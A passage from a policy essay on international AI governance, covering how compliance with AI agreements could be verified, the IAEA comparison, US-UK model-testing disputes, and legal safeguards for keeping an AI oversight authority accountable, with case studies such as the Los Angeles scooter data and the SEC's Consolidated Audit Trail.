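The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They leave several problems for others to solve. The same model can give slightly different results on the same input, which makes it hard to repeat a computation exactly. Users' prompts can contain hidden messages. Guards would also have to make sure nobody adds a cable or carries out a disk. The gateway would not stop secret work inside the data centre, but it would make the results hard to get out.

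Inspectors could also use simpler measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting the chips and comparing the power they should use with the power the site draws. If 10,000 declared chips should need 10 megawatts and the meter shows 13, the site may have about 3,000 undeclared chips, or its cooling system may just be inefficient. The discrepancy is therefore a reason to inspect, but not proof of cheating.

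### How mature the techniques are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews six ways to check compliance, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews. An agreement might, for example, allow developers to release a frontier model widely only after it has passed certain tests. The table summarises the findings.

| Technique | What it would tell the inspector | Maturity | What is missing |
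|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What code, data and models the chips used | Some features are already common | Proof that the chips match their published designs, and a way to verify the code they run |
| Network taps between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Suitable taps still have to be designed or identified | Methods for analysing the traffic, and small computing centres that both sides trust |
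| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems | Better predictions of power use, tests for faked data, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Ready to use | Evidence of how well they work |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Ready to use | Evidence that they would expose trained liars |
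| National intelligence | Signs of hidden data centres or false declarations | In use for other purposes | A way for third parties to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the first three techniques until much more research is done. They call for pilot projects and for teams that try to defeat the equipment. The last three techniques could be used sooner and may also be the best way to find a secret data centre, because inspectors cannot attach a meter to an undeclared one.

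They also warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so ordinary businesses would not be affected. If a device can also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Even perfect verification of this kind would not replace supervision in use. It could confirm that the American company had deployed the version of its model that passed the agreed tests, but somebody in Kenya would still have to compare the model's rankings with the diagnoses to discover that it ranks sepsis patients too low.

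### Is the nuclear comparison a good one?

Critics point out that inspectors can measure plutonium but not a model's abilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the measurements that make it credible. Supporters reply that inspectors can count chips and data centres instead. Counting works well when a developer is training a frontier model or serving it to millions of people. It works poorly for a finished model, which someone can copy to a disk and run on far fewer chips, and fails almost completely for open-weight models.

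Another criticism is that states do not agree about the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts this with 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what nuclear weapons do. Even then, states took 12 years to found the IAEA and 23 to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 states have since joined the agency. An AI authority could likewise start small. Baker and colleagues add that shocks such as the Cuban missile crisis have led rivals to cooperate quickly. Still, states should not wait for a disaster before they cooperate on AI.

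*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Some critics think it has failed, citing Iraq and North Korea, but it gained wider powers after its failure in Iraq. The IAEA seems to make cheating harder and riskier without being able to stop a determined state.

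The difference in speed between AI development and diplomacy is a harder problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that AI develops much faster, and a treaty naming particular tests or computing thresholds could be out of date before it took effect. States could put the principles in the treaty and let a technical committee update the details, but they would then have to trust that committee, and companies would have a strong reason to influence it.

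### The dispute over who tests first

Governments currently rely on informal requests. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

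An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and explained, "Because they're American companies". This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws could expose American networks before anyone has repaired them. But the British institute was also looking for dangers, and a delay leaves less time to fix whatever it finds. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to certain US organisations.

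The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had already reversed its decision, so developers could again give Britain early access (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Britain has no legal right to the models, so another request could stop its access again. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, can point to a signed agreement when a state turns them away.

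### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

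Burnham also offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Its help could be valuable to a country like Kenya that has no testing institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain will therefore be asking other states to accept safeguards that it has not yet made binding at home.

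The announcement does not mention a new international authority, inspections or a right to data. American opposition would make these hard to obtain. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

Without a new body, states could still agree to use one format for incident reports, share reports of incidents that affect each other's citizens, and each name an office that answers foreign authorities within a fixed time. The Kenyan regulator could then send its counts of missed sepsis cases, by model version, to the American office. That office might have ten days to obtain the developer's explanation of the update, and would warn other countries whose hospitals use the same version.

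## Keeping the authority accountable

An authority that can read an insurer's records and order a chatbot's maker to change its product can misuse both powers. Officials might search the medicines chatbot's conversations for people who asked about abortion drugs, or pass names to the immigration service. Even if nobody searches, people who know that an authority receives their conversations may stop asking about embarrassing illnesses. An official who wants to punish an insurer for criticising a minister could send it 40 data requests a week and its competitors none. Secrecy makes such abuses harder to discover, and it can also hide the authority's failure to act on a warning.

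Encryption and one-way links protect the data from thieves but not from officials with permission to read it. Two older American schemes show how courts deal with that problem.

### Scooters in Los Angeles

In 2018 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation adopted a permit programme for electric scooter rental companies. *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Dep’t of Transp* (Gonzalez, 2023) explains that, to get a permit, companies had to send the city the location of every scooter in real time through an API. LAist reports that the city collected the start, end and route of each trip to bring order to the thousands of scooters on its streets.

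The data did not include riders' names, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that it was accurate to within a few feet and could easily identify them (EFF). For example, if a scooter leaves the same house every Tuesday and stops at the same clinic, a neighbour could probably name the rider.

Two riders, Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo, sued in June 2020 to stop the city from collecting and storing precise locations, according to ACLU SoCal, which helped bring the case. They relied on California law and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. A judge dismissed the case in February 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2022 (Hurwitz, 2022, *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot*).

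The main obstacle for the city was *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's location history. The appeals court distinguished scooters from phones because a rider chooses to rent a scooter and knows that the company tracks it, whereas a phone reports its location without its owner doing anything. The court also reasoned that a scooter's record consists of short trips by many people, while a phone's record shows where one person goes almost all the time. The claim under California law failed because the statute did not let Sanchez bring such a case.

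The courts dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so they never examined what the city did with the trip data. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the ruling also leaves open whether police need a warrant to get records of a particular customer's past trips.

An AI authority could try to use the same reasoning to justify collecting chatbot logs in bulk, since people knowingly type their symptoms into a company's product. That would be legally risky, because a conversation about an illness reveals much more than a scooter trip and is closer to an email. In 2010 another federal appeals court held that police need a warrant for emails stored with a provider. Even lawful collection can take in more data than necessary. Los Angeles needed to know where trips ended to find scooters blocking the pavement, but it didn't need the routes.

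### A database of every stock order

The Consolidated Audit Trail records orders to buy or sell shares and options on US markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012. The trail follows each order from when a broker receives it until someone changes, cancels or completes it. This helps catch traders who place large orders to move a price and then cancel them, because records of completed trades do not show the cancelled orders.

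The database became much larger and more expensive than planned. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the 2016 plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. The SEC had expected the database to cost $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was $248 million, and the 2026 budget was still about $156 million after savings.

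The plan originally required names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC exempted social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and Americans' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the operators delete the personal data they already held. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

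This two-step design would also suit AI records, which could identify a customer only by a code. But it moves some of the risk to the second step. An industry group told the SEC that a single broker's reply through the older request system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether trading records without names raise privacy concerns.

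Opponents of the database have had more success in court over money than over privacy. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action argue that the database violates the Constitution. The court paused the case while the SEC reviewed the system, but brokers had to keep reporting (Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action but Reporting Must Continue*). The court first set the pause to end in January 2026, then extended it to July. That month the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) asked for an end to the delays and called the database the largest compulsory collection of personal financial data in American history.

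The dispute over funding moved faster. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the database's funding plan in a case brought by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade association. The court put its decision on hold so the SEC could study the costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Citadel then demanded $119 million back. In February 2026 the SEC declined to immediately stop the operators from spending money collected under the old plan (Law360's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC*). The SEC approved a new plan in March, which Citadel and the association also challenged. That case was still pending in late May, when the Cato Institute (2026) filed a brief supporting them.

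A trading firm that pays millions in fees can afford years of litigation, but an ordinary investor usually cannot. Most people whose chatbot conversations reached an authority could not afford it either, and many would never know that the authority had their conversations.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and to pay for it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The securities industry had asked for the takeover. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present arrangement for insular decisions and cost overruns. The change would make responsibility clearer, and Congress could cut the budget if it disliked the results. But the SEC would then run a database that its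 own staff search, so an outside body should check those searches.

### The secret framework for frontier models

The government's framework for reviewing frontier models before release, written under the executive order of June 2026, is harder to check than either of these schemes. The White House finished it by 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

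On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to keep some parts secret. But they want the standards, requirements and structure made public, partly so that Congress can use them when it writes AI laws.

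Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon released 132 almost entirely blacked-out pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

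The government had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders also could not check whether two developers with similar models received the same treatment. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, is concerned that secrecy helps the largest companies. This seems plausible, because a small developer cannot plan a release date if it does not know whether its next model needs a review.

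There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them. Attackers could also learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and companies might not share unreleased models unless officials promised to keep the details confidential. These reasons apply to the tests and their results, but they do not explain why the government cannot publish its legal authority for the reviews, its criteria for choosing trusted partners, or how many models it has reviewed and how long each review took.

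### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic began early in 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from its contracts.

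It acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. In California, a federal judge provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A company can challenge the other designation only in the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic filed its challenge on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). A document setting out the department's determination was dated 3 March, but according to Anthropic (2026) the company did not receive it until 19 March, ten days after filing.

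In April the court declined to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a dissatisfied customer can simply stop buying, and that the label typically applies to companies from adversary countries (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

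On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's concern is serious, because an army that relies on a model during an operation needs to know that the supplier will not change it or make it refuse orders. Judges also know less than officers about what an operation requires, which is a reason to give the department some discretion. But any supplier that updates its model can influence it, so the same concern could apply to Anthropic's competitors. The government could answer that a supplier that has insisted on limits is more likely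 to enforce them.

The rulings are legally compatible because they concern different statutes. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the government calling the designations "distinct agency actions". But a company can still be excluded under one designation after winning against the other.

The Defense Department acted as a customer here, not as a supervising authority, but it includes the NSA, which tests frontier models for the government. A developer in a dispute with the department may therefore hesitate to show the NSA its next model. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. One useful limit would be to bar officials who test models from sharing the results with those who award contracts, except when a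 test reveals a danger to a system the government already uses.

### Limits on using the data

The simplest safeguard is a law that limits what officials may use the data for. The Consolidated Audit Trail's rule restricts use of its data to surveillance and regulation and bars regulators from using it commercially. But a regulator can describe almost any search as regulatory. The SEC asked how to stop staff from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". An AI law could be more specific and forbid, for example, the use of chatbot records in immigration or tax cases. A later legislature could still repeal that ban, so the authority should also avoid collecting data that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

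The law can also require a warrant before officials connect a record to a person. For the claims agent, the authority could study refusals by claim code and go to a judge only if it needed a customer's name without that customer's consent. However, the judge usually hears only the authority's side. Warrants are also slow, so the law would need an exception for emergencies, with a judge reviewing the search within a day or two. Warrants do not help when the data identifies someone without a name, as with the scooter rider who visits the clinic.

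Companies can sometimes object on their own behalf. In 2019 a federal judge provisionally blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on their hosts every month. But a company that depends on the authority's goodwill may prefer to comply, and it may care less about its customers' privacy than they do.

### Checking the authority's searches

The authority should log every search its staff make, including the official's name and the case number, and another body should review the log. A sample can be enough. If staff make 2,000 searches a month, ten of them improper, and a reviewer reads 100 at random, each improper search has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is:

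After one month: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After six months: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Software could find improper searches sooner by flagging any search for a single person or company that matches no open case. But an official can invent a case to justify a search, and the log would not show the real motive. The reviewer should also compare how often the authority questions each company. If one insurer receives 40 requests a week and similar insurers receive two, the authority should have to explain the difference.

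The reviewer must also be hard to dismiss. US agencies have inspectors general for this kind of work, but President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025. A reviewer who answers to the legislature or a court would be safer, though legislators may also favour some companies.

### Publication, trade secrets and appeals

Requiring the authority to publish figures on its work lets people outside government notice patterns. Every three months, it could report how many requests, warnings and orders it issued, how many searches identified a person, and how many alarms it closed without action. An attacker would learn little from these totals, but the public could also miss a lot, such as 250 of 300 requests going to one company. The reviewer could see the company names and publish a warning if the distribution looked unfair.

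Publication can conflict with the protection of trade secrets. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public. Companies need this protection because a competitor could learn a lot from the details of an unreleased model. But they also have a reason to label everything confidential, including a refusal rate that would only embarrass them. The law could require companies to justify each label, and let the authority overrule a label after giving the company time to appeal.

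An appeal to a court is the main protection against an unfair order, but it can be slow. In the Anthropic case, almost seven months passed between the determination and the ruling. Judges may also defer to officials on security, and if the evidence is secret, the company may be unable to answer it. An authority could reduce these problems by giving its reasons with the order and letting a lawyer with security clearance see the secret evidence. Faster hearings would also help. California, for example, must hold a hearing within 21 days when a driverless car company asks for one.

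Finally, the legislature can give the authority's powers an expiry date, so that it has to vote to keep them. This works poorly if legislators do not know how officials use a power. The law that the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times and ended the bulk collection only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. A useful power can also lapse because of an unrelated political quarrel. Several months before the vote, the authority should therefore have to publish evidence of what it has found through its data link.

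### Who answers for inaction

An authority that receives live data cannot easily claim that it did not know about a fault, because its own records show when the warning arrived. But it may still be able to ignore the warning without anyone having to answer for it.

The best-known example is the SEC's failure to stop Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in December 2008. The next year, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and never investigated them competently. Investors sued, but federal appeals courts dismissed their cases in 2013, because US law generally shields the government from damages for decisions that involve judgement or policy. The SEC disciplined eight employees but fired none.

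The shield is weaker when the law prescribes a specific step. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because the family alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. An AI law could likewise require the authority to open each alarm within a set time, make certain checks and write down why it did or did not act. The table shows who might then answer for a missed alarm about the 50 wrongly refused households.

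| What happened to the alarm | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody opened it in time because too few staff were on duty | The head of the authority, or the legislature if it had refused to pay for more |
| The analyst skipped a required check | The analyst and the head of team |
| The analyst made every check and reasonably judged the alarm false | Nobody personally, but the authority should improve its checks |
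| A senior official rejected the order that staff recommended | That official, based on the written reasons |
| The authority had no power to act | The legislature, if the authority had told it about the gap |

Punishing officials for every missed alarm would be a mistake. Most alarms about rare faults are false, and an analyst who feared for her job would recommend suspending systems that work well. An authority liable for everything it received might also ask for less data. Liability for skipping required steps avoids most of these problems. Staff could still complete the steps carelessly, so the reviewer should reopen a random sample of closed alarms.

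The insurer must stay responsible as well. It might argue in court that the authority had received the records of all 50 refusals and never objected. The law should therefore state that the authority's receipt of a company's data does not count as approval of what the company does.

The households also need a remedy. They could have the right to complain to the authority and receive a decision, with reasons, within 30 days. If the authority missed that deadline, a court could order it to make a decision, without telling it what to decide.
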